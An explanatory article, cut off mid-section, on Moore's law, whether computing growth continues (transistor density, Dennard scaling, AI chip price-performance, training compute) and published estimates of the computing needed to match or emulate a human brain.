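# Moore's law, artificial intelligence and the simulation of brains

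## What is Moore's law, and why is it applied to brains?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip (or integrated circuit) is a piece of silicon that holds many of them in one circuit. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, described the trend in 1965. Since the late 1970s, researchers have extrapolated it to estimate when computers would match the human brain. Some wanted to know when machines would be as intelligent as people, and others when a computer could simulate the brain's circuits. Both groups used the same growth curve, though their goals require different amounts of computing and different kinds of knowledge.

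### What Moore observed

Moore was a chemist by training and ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), he was mainly interested in cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the price of its silicon and packaging, so each component gets cheaper. But a more complex circuit is also more likely to be faulty, and past a certain size the losses outweigh the savings. So at any given time, there is a number of components per chip that makes each one cheapest. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and thought it was doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

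According to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the law, Moore drew his trend line through only five data points, from the years 1959 to 1964. He was confident in the rate over the short term and called it "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term, but saw no reason why it should not hold for at least ten years.

The yearly doubling did roughly hold, and ten years later Moore analysed where the growth had come from. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, compared a single transistor of 1959 with a memory chip of 1975. Sixteen yearly doublings multiply the number of components by about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on insulation and wiring.

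The newest memory chips already packed their parts almost as tightly as possible, and Moore thought better packing could add at most another factor of four. He expected chip area and line width to keep improving as before, so the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. This roughly matches the past gains from area and line width, a factor of 640 in sixteen years, which is a doubling every 1.7 years.

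Nothing in physics makes the number double. In Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject, the company calls Moore's law an observation that became a target for itself and its competitors, and it denies that the law is a scientific one. The Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Anyone who wants to extrapolate should keep this in mind. The doubling went on because companies kept paying for it and engineers kept finding new tricks, and it can slow down when either the money or the tricks run short. (Whether it has slowed since is a separate, factual question.)

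People also use the name "Moore's law" for other things. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) started from the version in which processor speed doubles every eighteen months, but admitted in a note that it is unclear exactly what the law is. The doubling time had varied between one and two years, and Moore had counted components, not speed. Bostrom proposed restating the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Most forecasts about brains extrapolate this measure, called price-performance, which is the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. It is a looser sense of "Moore's law", and it can improve without transistors getting any smaller.

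### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron, or nerve cell, specialises in signalling. It collects input on branching fibres called dendrites and sends output down a longer fibre, the axon. When the input pushes the neuron's voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels along the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, it releases molecules that cross a narrow gap and make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength and change with experience, which is why neuroscientists look for the basis of most memory there.

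The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, by the usual estimate. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), about 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume; about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, and fewer than a billion are elsewhere. Neurons recorded in the human cortex and hippocampus often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes per second, though some cortical neurons reach 10 or 20 during a task.

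The estimate of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its fame suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that four brains only support an average between 73 and 99 billion. When Roberto Lent's group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women, they found an average of 67 billion, with a range of about 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025) still defended the usual number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, replying to Goriely that post-mortem human brains are hard to study, though he too recommended caution with such estimates.

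Synapse counts vary much more. Zanichelli and colleagues give 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and about 164 trillion (plus or minus 17 per cent) for the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. If the neocortical figure is right, 100 trillion is too low for the whole brain. Part of the spread comes from multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron, for which Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, found published values from 1,000 to about 30,000. The high value comes from a sample of only 158 neurons, all of them in the cortex. Each synapse joins two neurons, so anyone who counts both incoming and outgoing contacts must halve the product, as Nowinski does.

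### Measuring computing

Forecasters needed a common unit to compare brains with computers. Early forecasters used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Later writers mostly count in FLOP. One FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them done per second. Carlsmith (2020) used FLOP/s in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, his study of the brain for the foundation Open Philanthropy. MIPS cannot be converted exactly to FLOP/s, because an instruction on a modern chip may carry out many FLOP or none.

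Both units measure speed, not total work. Running a finished system takes a certain number of operations per second for as long as it runs. Training an AI model, which means adjusting its internal numbers on examples until it performs well, takes a certain total number of operations, which a big machine can complete faster than a small one. A computer that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 100 days completes about 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

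The roboticist Hans Moravec already had this distinction in mind in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He imagined factory supercomputers, a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor, that would do the learning once. The makers would then copy the results into any number of robots. Animals can't do this, since each has to learn for itself. So a computer as fast as a brain might be able to run a humanlike mind but still be much too slow to train one in a reasonable time.

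### From a trend to a date

Suppose that computing power doubles at a steady rate. After n doublings it is 2ⁿ times what it was, so the number of doublings that will close a gap is the base-2 logarithm of the gap. Multiplying by the length of each doubling gives the wait:

years = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level)

Closing a thousandfold gap takes almost exactly ten doublings (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97). The wait is therefore ten years if the doubling time is one year, twenty if it is two years, and thirty if it is three.

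A wrong estimate of the brain's computing needs has a fairly small effect on the date the formula predicts. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as expected, this adds 3.3 doublings, or less than seven years at the two-year rate. The disputed range of neuron numbers, 61 to 99 billion, is only about 0.7 of a doubling, so it shifts the date by less than a year and a half even if computing needs rise in proportion to neurons. Errors in the doubling time matter more because they change the whole wait in proportion. A millionfold gap takes about twenty years to close at one doubling a year and about sixty at one every three years. The formula also works only if the doubling time stays constant, and Moore had to revise his after a decade.

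### The argument from hardware to intelligence

Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) gives an early version of the argument. Moravec put the gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of a million and concluded that it could close in ten years. Computing power would have to double every six months for that to happen, so he can't have been relying on Moore's rate alone. He also thought that existing electronics could supply more computing power than researchers were getting.

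The general argument has three premises:

1. A brain performs a finite amount of computing, which one can estimate.
2. Affordable hardware will reach that amount at a date one can predict from the trend.
3. Once hardware matches the brain's computing, people can build a machine that matches its intelligence.

Forecasters mostly assume that the brain does a finite amount of computing. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, assumes at the outset that powerful enough computers could in principle do the brain's cognitive tasks. Bostrom mentions Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's proposal that thinking depends on quantum states inside neurons, but sets it aside as implausible. The difficulty is in estimating how much computing the brain does, and Bostrom's own range covered a factor of a thousand.

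The predicted date depends heavily on what "affordable" means. Moravec thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when people are plentiful, so he looked for the date at which a $1,000 machine would do. If a dollar buys the same amount of computing at either size, cutting the budget from $20 million to $1,000 requires a 20,000-fold improvement, or a little over fourteen doublings. That takes about fourteen years at the yearly doubling Moravec saw in the late 1990s and almost twenty-nine at Moore's two-year pace. Two forecasters could therefore agree about both the brain and the trend and still differ by decades. Bostrom also worried that the trend probably has little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. For longer forecasts, he thought, one has to look directly at what is physically feasible.

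The step from computing to intelligence is the most disputed. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, wrote that existing computers were already good enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, we learn very little about AI from the date when hardware catches up with the brain. Moravec, by contrast, thought that AI had improved about as fast as the machines available to researchers. Bostrom agreed that hardware had held the field back, but he treated software as a separate problem that still had to be solved.

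The premise about intelligence is false if read strictly, because a fast computer with no program does nothing. Defenders of the argument need the weaker claim that the right software will follow fairly soon after the hardware.

### Borrowing from the brain and copying it

Bostrom expected researchers to get the software by studying the brain, and there are two rather different ways to do so.

Artificial neural networks are loosely based on the brain. They consist of simple units with adjustable connections, and training sets the strength of each connection from examples. Bostrom thought it would be enough to find the brain's learning rules and rough starting structure and then supply plenty of sensory input, without biological realism. He doubted that backpropagation, the standard training method, would work well for large networks. Developers still use it to train today's AI models, which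 are very large networks.

The alternative is to copy the brain's circuits. Researchers measure which neurons connect to which and how they respond, and a computer then calculates their activity step by step. Bostrom's extreme case was uploading, in which someone makes a detailed three-dimensional map of a particular person's brain and runs it as a program.

The designers of an artificial neural network can use as few operations as the task requires, whereas a simulation of a biological circuit needs more computation for every detail it includes. Bostrom remarked that there is no limit to how much computing power neuroscientists can use to simulate a single neuron. Hardware could therefore be sufficient for humanlike intelligence long before it is sufficient for a detailed model of a human brain.

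Neuroscientists call almost any computer model of neural activity a brain simulation, whether or not it reproduces what a particular brain does. "Emulation" has a stricter meaning. Following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that matches a system's outputs because it implements the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They call a model only a simulation if it matches the outputs without necessarily reproducing the causes.

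In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if someone asks it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

Researchers don't yet know how much detail is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and whether connections change with experience, and they set a minimum that a model has to meet to count as an emulation. They also require a "whole brain" model to include at least 90 per cent of the neurons. A model that meets the minimum may still be a poor emulation, because researchers have to measure separately how well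 its predictions match the living brain.

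## Is computing power still growing exponentially?

Computing power is still growing exponentially by most measures, but smaller transistors are no longer the main reason. Until the mid-2000s, shrinking a transistor also made it faster and cheaper, so it hardly mattered which of several trends a forecaster called "Moore's law". It matters much more now, because transistor counts are still rising while single processors have almost stopped getting faster. The amount of AI computing a dollar buys doubles about every 1.7 years. The computing used in the largest AI training runs grows roughly fivefold a year, mostly because companies keep spending more on them.

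### Four curves with one name

Moore's original law, which concerns the number of transistors per chip, held well for half a century. Voronoi's *Moore's Law has held true for more than half a century* gives 2,308 transistors for the average microprocessor of 1971 and about 58 billion for that of 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years. PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025* (2025) puts the microprocessor record at 184 billion, for Apple's M3 Ultra. That would be a doubling every 2.4 years since 2021. But the M3 Ultra is two pieces of silicon in one package, which lets makers raise the count without making the transistors smaller.

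Density, the number of transistors in a given area, shows the slowdown better. The physicist Richard Jones calculated in Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* that density doubled every 2.2 years until 2002. A redesign of the transistor kept it rising for another decade or so, but the pace has dropped markedly since about 2020. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expects A14, its process for 2028, to fit a little over 20 per cent more logic into the same area than N2, the process it introduced in 2025. At that rate, density would take about eleven years to double.

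The case for calling Moore's law dead is stronger when it comes to cost, which Moore also cared about. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) gave up on the law after championing it for more than 40 years, because the cost of a given area of silicon now rises faster than density. People usually call Moore's law alive based on transistor count and dead based on density or cost.

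Growth in the speed of single processors has slowed. According to Soft Machines, computing power grew by 50 per cent a year from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. In their textbook *Computer Architecture* (2017), John Hennessy and David Patterson put the growth of single-processor performance since 2015 at only about 3.5 per cent a year. An AI chip contains thousands of small processors that work at the same time, so its total performance can grow much faster. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman measured growth of 36 per cent a year for such chips.

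Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, which means it doubles about every 1.7 years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by their inflation-adjusted price. The uncertainty is considerable (36 to 66 per cent). Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year or so as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Growth has been about as fast over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 of 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so its price-performance is about 37 times as high. Over nine years, this is also a doubling about every 1.7 years.

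These are peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs run slower. Google's TPU v6e appears two and a half times as cost-effective as the GB300, partly because Epoch used what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU but the price Nvidia charges customers for the GB300, which includes Nvidia's profit.

The fourth curve is the total computing power of the largest machines. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large system of equations. The combined speed of all 500 rose from 1.17 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 1993 to 1.21 × 10¹⁸ in June 2018, doubling every 15 months (TOP500, 2018). By November 2026 it had reached 19.57 × 10¹⁸, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), so it has doubled about every 25 months since 2018.

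Growth in the latest six months was only 4.4 per cent, and TOP500 (2026) counted 27 new machines, the fewest ever. These figures are probably weak evidence about the technology. In ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the list's organisers suggest that growth has moved to AI data centres, most of which never enter the ranking.

Training runs for AI have grown far faster than supercomputers. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has increased fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, and 4.4-fold a year for AI models since 2010. Many developers keep their totals secret, so these trends depend partly on outside estimates. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations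 to train, and many took far fewer. A leading model therefore doesn't have to come from one of the largest training runs.

| Curve | Latest rate | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per microprocessor | 33% a year, 2021–2025 | 2.4 years | Voronoi, PCIM |
| Speed of a single processor | about 3.5% a year from 2015 | 20 years | Hennessy and Patterson |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 49% a year, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
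| Total speed of the TOP500 | 39% a year, 2018–2026 | 2.1 years | TOP500, Tom's Hardware |
| Training compute of leading language models | fivefold a year since 2020 | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |

### Dennard scaling and its end

Single processors used to get faster because engineers followed a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. The rule was to shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower its voltage by the same factor.

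1. Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on the chip.
2. Its capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, falls to 1/k.
3. With less charge to move, it can switch k times as often.
4. The power it uses for switching is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, which comes to 1/k × 1/k² × k = 1/k².
5. The chip has k² times as many transistors, each using 1/k² of the power, so it gives off no more heat than before.

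In a typical generation k was about 1.4, so chip makers got twice as many transistors, each 40 per cent faster, without needing better cooling.

The rule failed because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor turns on above a threshold voltage, and a chip that runs at a lower voltage needs a lower threshold to stay fast. But transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and this leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold drops. Making transistors smaller doesn't reduce this sensitivity, because it depends on temperature. The insulating layers inside transistors had also become so thin that current leaked through them. By the mid-2000s, leakage wasted so much power that voltages largely stopped falling at around one volt.

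If the voltage stays the same, step 4 gives 1/k × 1 × k = 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and the heat from a given area doubles with every generation. Even if designers keep the switching frequency the same, the heat rises by 40 per cent. They therefore stopped raising frequencies. Intel's Pentium 4 ran at up to 3.8 billion cycles per second in 2004. The processors in LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the current TOP500, run at 1.55 billion.

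### Parallel processors and shorter numbers

Designers could still use the extra transistors to build more processors. TSMC defended itself in *Moore's Law is not Dead* by pointing out that, since the 2000s, most gains have come from dividing work among many processing units (cores) and from better chip designs. The LineShine supercomputer has 13.8 million cores, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

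Graphics chips (GPUs) go furthest in this direction. Their designers devote less of the silicon to control circuits that speed up one long chain of instructions, and more to units that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Video games need this to colour millions of pixels. Artificial neural networks need it too, because most of their computation is multiplying large tables of numbers.

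AI programs can also use less precise arithmetic. Scientific programs usually store each number in 64 bits (binary digits), while AI programs often need only 16 or 8. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, and less data has to move to and from memory, so a chip can process more of them per second. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reaches 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard TOP500 test. TOP500 reports that it reaches 16.7 × 10¹⁸ on a version that does much of the work at lower precision and then corrects the result. A SoftBank machine built from Nvidia's Blackwell chips is 24 times as fast on this version as on the standard test.

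Such gains explain why AI chips improved so much while transistors shrank so slowly. According to Jones on Soft Machines, Moore's law in the strict sense contributed only a fraction of the improvement in Nvidia's H100, the chip behind much of the early AI boom, and much of the rest came from better ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic. But a 64-bit number can be halved in length only six times before it reaches one bit, and chip makers have already used most of those halvings.

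### How much is better chips and how much is money?

Training compute grows fivefold a year, while Epoch AI finds that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold. A dollar therefore buys roughly 1.43 times as much computing each year (5 divided by 3.5), which is close to the 1.49 that Epoch measured directly from chip sales.

Part of the extra money pays for longer runs, because a company that keeps the same chips busy for twice as long pays about twice as much. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. That leaves 3.5 ÷ 1.4 = 2.5 for higher spending per day of training:

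5 ≈ 1.43 (cheaper computing) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 2.5 (higher daily spending)

Because these factors multiply, their shares of the growth are calculated using logarithms. Cheaper computing accounts for ln 1.43 ÷ ln 5, or about 22 per cent. Longer runs account for 21 per cent and higher daily spending for 57 per cent. Together, these two increases in spending account for almost four-fifths of the growth.

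Epoch AI also split the trend since 2018 without using prices. Chips got 1.41 times as fast each year, developers used 1.69 times as many, and runs became 1.53 times as long. By the same logarithmic calculation, faster chips contributed 27 per cent of the growth. The two methods agree reasonably well, although chip speed isn't quite the same as value for money, because faster chips usually cost more.

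If spending and the length of training runs stopped growing, training compute would still increase by about 43 per cent a year. A thousandfold increase would then take a little over 19 years, compared with about four at the present rate.

### The law of accelerating returns

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks the growth will outlast any one kind of hardware. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. His chart starts with the electromechanical tabulators of the 1890 US census and continues through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law in the strict sense covers only the integrated circuits.

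Kurzweil's explanation is that each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as engineers exhaust its potential. The slowdown increases the pressure to develop a replacement, which people can design using the best existing computers. He expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips. He also claimed that the growth rate was rising, with price-performance doubling every three years early in the twentieth century, every two in the 1950s and 1960s, and every year by 2001.

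Some critics suspect that Kurzweil's trends come from his choice of data. Most of their criticism concerns a related chart, which shows major events in evolution and technology arriving at ever shorter intervals. The biologist PZ Myers objected that many of the events were arbitrary. Kurzweil answered with events from fifteen lists by other people, which showed the same acceleration. This addresses the charge that he picked the events himself, but all fifteen lists could share a bias, because people remember more milestones from recent times.

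The computing chart is better supported. The economist William Nordhaus (2007) assembled his own data in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* and also found an enormous rise. But he found a sharp break around the Second World War, which doesn't fit well with a smooth law covering the whole century.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, made a different objection in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential early on and then flattens towards a ceiling. On a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, the shortfall from a pure exponential equals the fraction of the ceiling already reached. Growth that has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling is therefore only 1 per cent below the exponential, a difference too small to see in real data. This means a century of data that closely fit an exponential is compatible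 with a ceiling not far ahead. At the yearly doubling Kurzweil described, an exponential would rise from 1 per cent of the ceiling to the ceiling itself in less than seven years.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that Kurzweil's law only summarizes past progress and could stop holding. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that they had confused one technology with the whole sequence of technologies. When vacuum tubes stopped shrinking, for example, transistors replaced them. He compared his law to thermodynamics, where a gas behaves predictably as a whole even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule.

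The comparison is weak, because a gas contains trillions of trillions of molecules and Kurzweil's sequence contains four handovers. He has a point that a flattening S-curve for silicon wouldn't by itself end the growth of computing. But the next technology has to arrive in time, and so far it hasn't: today's GPUs are still silicon integrated circuits, although makers have begun to stack them. The claim that growth keeps speeding up has also done badly. On Epoch's figures the doubling time is 1.7 years, longer than the one year Kurzweil gave in 2001. (His chart covered whole computers and Epoch's covers AI chips, so the comparison is rough.)

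### More researchers for every doubling

Even the steady growth in transistor counts took more and more research to sustain. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending at chip companies and their equipment suppliers by the wages of skilled workers. Transistor counts grew by about 35 per cent a year throughout, but by 2014 it took 18 times as many effective researchers to keep this up as in 1971.

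Research productivity fell by almost 7 per cent a year, halving about once a decade, so each two-year doubling needed some 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. A forecaster who extends the old curve is therefore also assuming that the research effort will keep growing exponentially. The finding doesn't show that growth must stop, since the industry did pay for all those researchers as its market expanded. But it is evidence against the idea that better computers make the next step easier, because any help they gave was outweighed by other growing difficulties.

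### What further growth depends on

Engineers still see some room to make chips denser. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports on the plans of imec, a Belgian research centre. Names like "0.3 nm" are marketing labels and no longer describe the size of anything on the chip, as Jones explains on Soft Machines. He also describes a 2023 international industry roadmap in which engineers stack one transistor on top of another by 2031. After that, the roadmap projects more layers but no further shrinking.

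Some of these plans have already slipped. According to the forum post *The pace of progress 4 years later*, the industry postponed one target for wire spacing from 2028 to 2033, and the newest processes make the memory cells on processors less than 20 per cent denser. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that a new process takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high volume (TrendForce, 2026). TSMC will follow A14 with A13 in 2029, which makes a chip only 6 per cent smaller, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC unveils A13 process at North American forum*. If price-performance is to keep doubling every 1.7 years, most of the gain will have to come from design, packaging and lower profit margins.

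Investment is the bigger question for training runs, because higher spending has driven most of their growth. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year, the equivalent of today's $1 billion run would cost over $500 billion in five years. Epoch AI estimates that total capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year and thinks that speeding up the build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

The leading developers can grow for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of it in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But if the developers' computing grew twice as fast as the world's, they would be using all the world's AI computing within about two years.

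Longer runs will probably stop adding to growth even sooner. Epoch AI calculates that a run longer than about nine months makes no economic sense, and expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027. Without the factor of 1.4 from longer runs, fivefold growth would slow to 3.6-fold, unless developers buy more chips to make up for it.

These chips need electricity, although their rising efficiency offsets some of the growth in demand (Rahman, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). If each year's run uses five times as much computing, lasts 1.4 times as long and has chips 1.4 times as efficient, it needs 5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4), or about 2.5 times as much power. The largest AI data centres already approach a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt site in about two years and expects the trends to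 continue through 2030. That looks plausible for the next few years, but at this rate power demand would rise almost a hundredfold in five years.

Finally, programs have to be able to use the hardware. A program whose steps must run in sequence gains almost nothing from a million extra cores, and one that needs 64-bit accuracy throughout gains nothing from 8-bit circuits. AI training suits the new machines unusually well, but many scientific programs spend much of their time waiting for data, because memory has improved more slowly than processors. TOP500 publishes a second test that resembles these programs more closely than its main test does. LineShine reaches 22 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on this second test, 1 per cent of its speed on the main one.

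## How much computing would it take to match a human brain?

To predict from hardware trends when computers will match a human brain, a forecaster also needs an estimate of how many operations per second that would take. Published estimates range widely, from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, mainly because people mean different things by "match". Estimates for a machine that can do what a brain does mostly fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, while estimates for copying the brain's biology are mostly higher. All of these figures are for running a finished system, not for training one.

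### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose work a computer could already do, and he picked the retina, the thin layer of neurons at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, treated it as a detector of edges and motion. About a million fibres leave the retina, each reporting on one small patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed around 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. This gives

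1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so for the whole brain he got

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Grace (2015) converted this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, using the typical relation between the two units in past computers.

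In the mid-1980s Moravec had started from the same 1,000 MIPS but arrived at only 10 million MIPS for the brain. He later explained that he had scaled up by the number of neurons, and that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. A larger neuron usually has room for more synapses, so it probably does more work. But volume isn't an ideal measure either, because much of the brain consists of long-distance wiring. Scaling the same 1,000 MIPS by the neuron counts in his 1998 chapter (100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain) would multiply it by only 1,000, giving 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate based on volume.

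The figure for the retina is also doubtful. In his study for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith points out that a retina does more than detect edges and motion; it can also anticipate movement and adapt to different lighting, for example. Artificial neural networks that predict the signals leaving the retina need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain multiplies either estimate by between 1,000 and a million, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, mass or energy use. The networks therefore imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain, and Moravec's figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵. Carlsmith gave the higher range little weight, because these networks may use far more computing than the task requires.

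Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS was meant for efficient programs that would imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. He didn't think it was enough to simulate a brain neuron by neuron. It would allow only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, and a real neuron can fire up to 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second.

### Counting connections

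The most common method is to multiply the number of neurons by the number of connections per neuron and by how often each connection does something. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, calculated

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Two of these numbers now look wrong, one too low and the other too high. A thousand connections per neuron makes 100 trillion synapses, which is at the bottom of the current range. Two hundred calculations per second is far too many if a synapse needs a calculation only when a spike arrives, since most neurons average a few spikes per second or fewer. With ten times as many synapses and one spike per second, the same multiplication gives 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

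Unrealistic firing rates still appear in recent work. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, based on multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, the fastest that a neuron can physically fire. No brain has all its neurons firing at top speed. At one spike per second, the range would be 8.6 × 10¹³ to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

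Kurzweil later gave separate figures for copying the brain and for matching its abilities. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he estimated in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that the brain has 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second and that each takes about 1,000 calculations to model, so a detailed copy would need 10¹⁹ calculations per second. But he thought 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough for programs that do the same job as each brain region, because working models of regions had needed far less computing than simulating their neurons would take.

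### How much biology to include

The 2008 roadmap for brain emulation gives a separate estimate for each level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, counted the items that a computer would have to keep track of, the operations needed to update each one, and the number of updates per second. These are their main levels:

| What the model tracks | Items | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
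|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10¹⁸ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10¹⁹ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| States and locations of protein complexes | 10²¹ | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
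| Individual molecules | 10²⁵ | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

(The numbers in the second row actually multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed total.)

The computing required rises by fifteen orders of magnitude between a model of groups of neurons and a model of protein complexes. Eight of these come from having more items to track, four from more frequent updates and three from more work per update. Two people could accept every number in the table and still differ by a factor of a quadrillion if one thinks a model must include proteins and the other thinks groups of neurons are enough. Very little of the range comes from disagreement about the brain's anatomy.

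Participants at the workshop behind the roadmap found three levels of detail most plausible: spikes, electrical activity within neurons, and small molecules. Even among these, the computing required varies by a factor of ten million. Grace estimated that, at 2015 prices, the computing would have cost about $100,000 an hour for the spiking model and $1 trillion an hour for the one with small molecules. Moravec's estimate came to $3 an hour.

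### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to do the brain's tasks, whatever the method. He consulted more than 30 experts and relied mostly on a count of the brain's signals. He reasoned that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can therefore leave out most of the chemistry that produces them.

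He budgeted for synapses and neurons separately:

synapses: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ × 0.1 to 1 spike per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

neurons: 10¹¹ × 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

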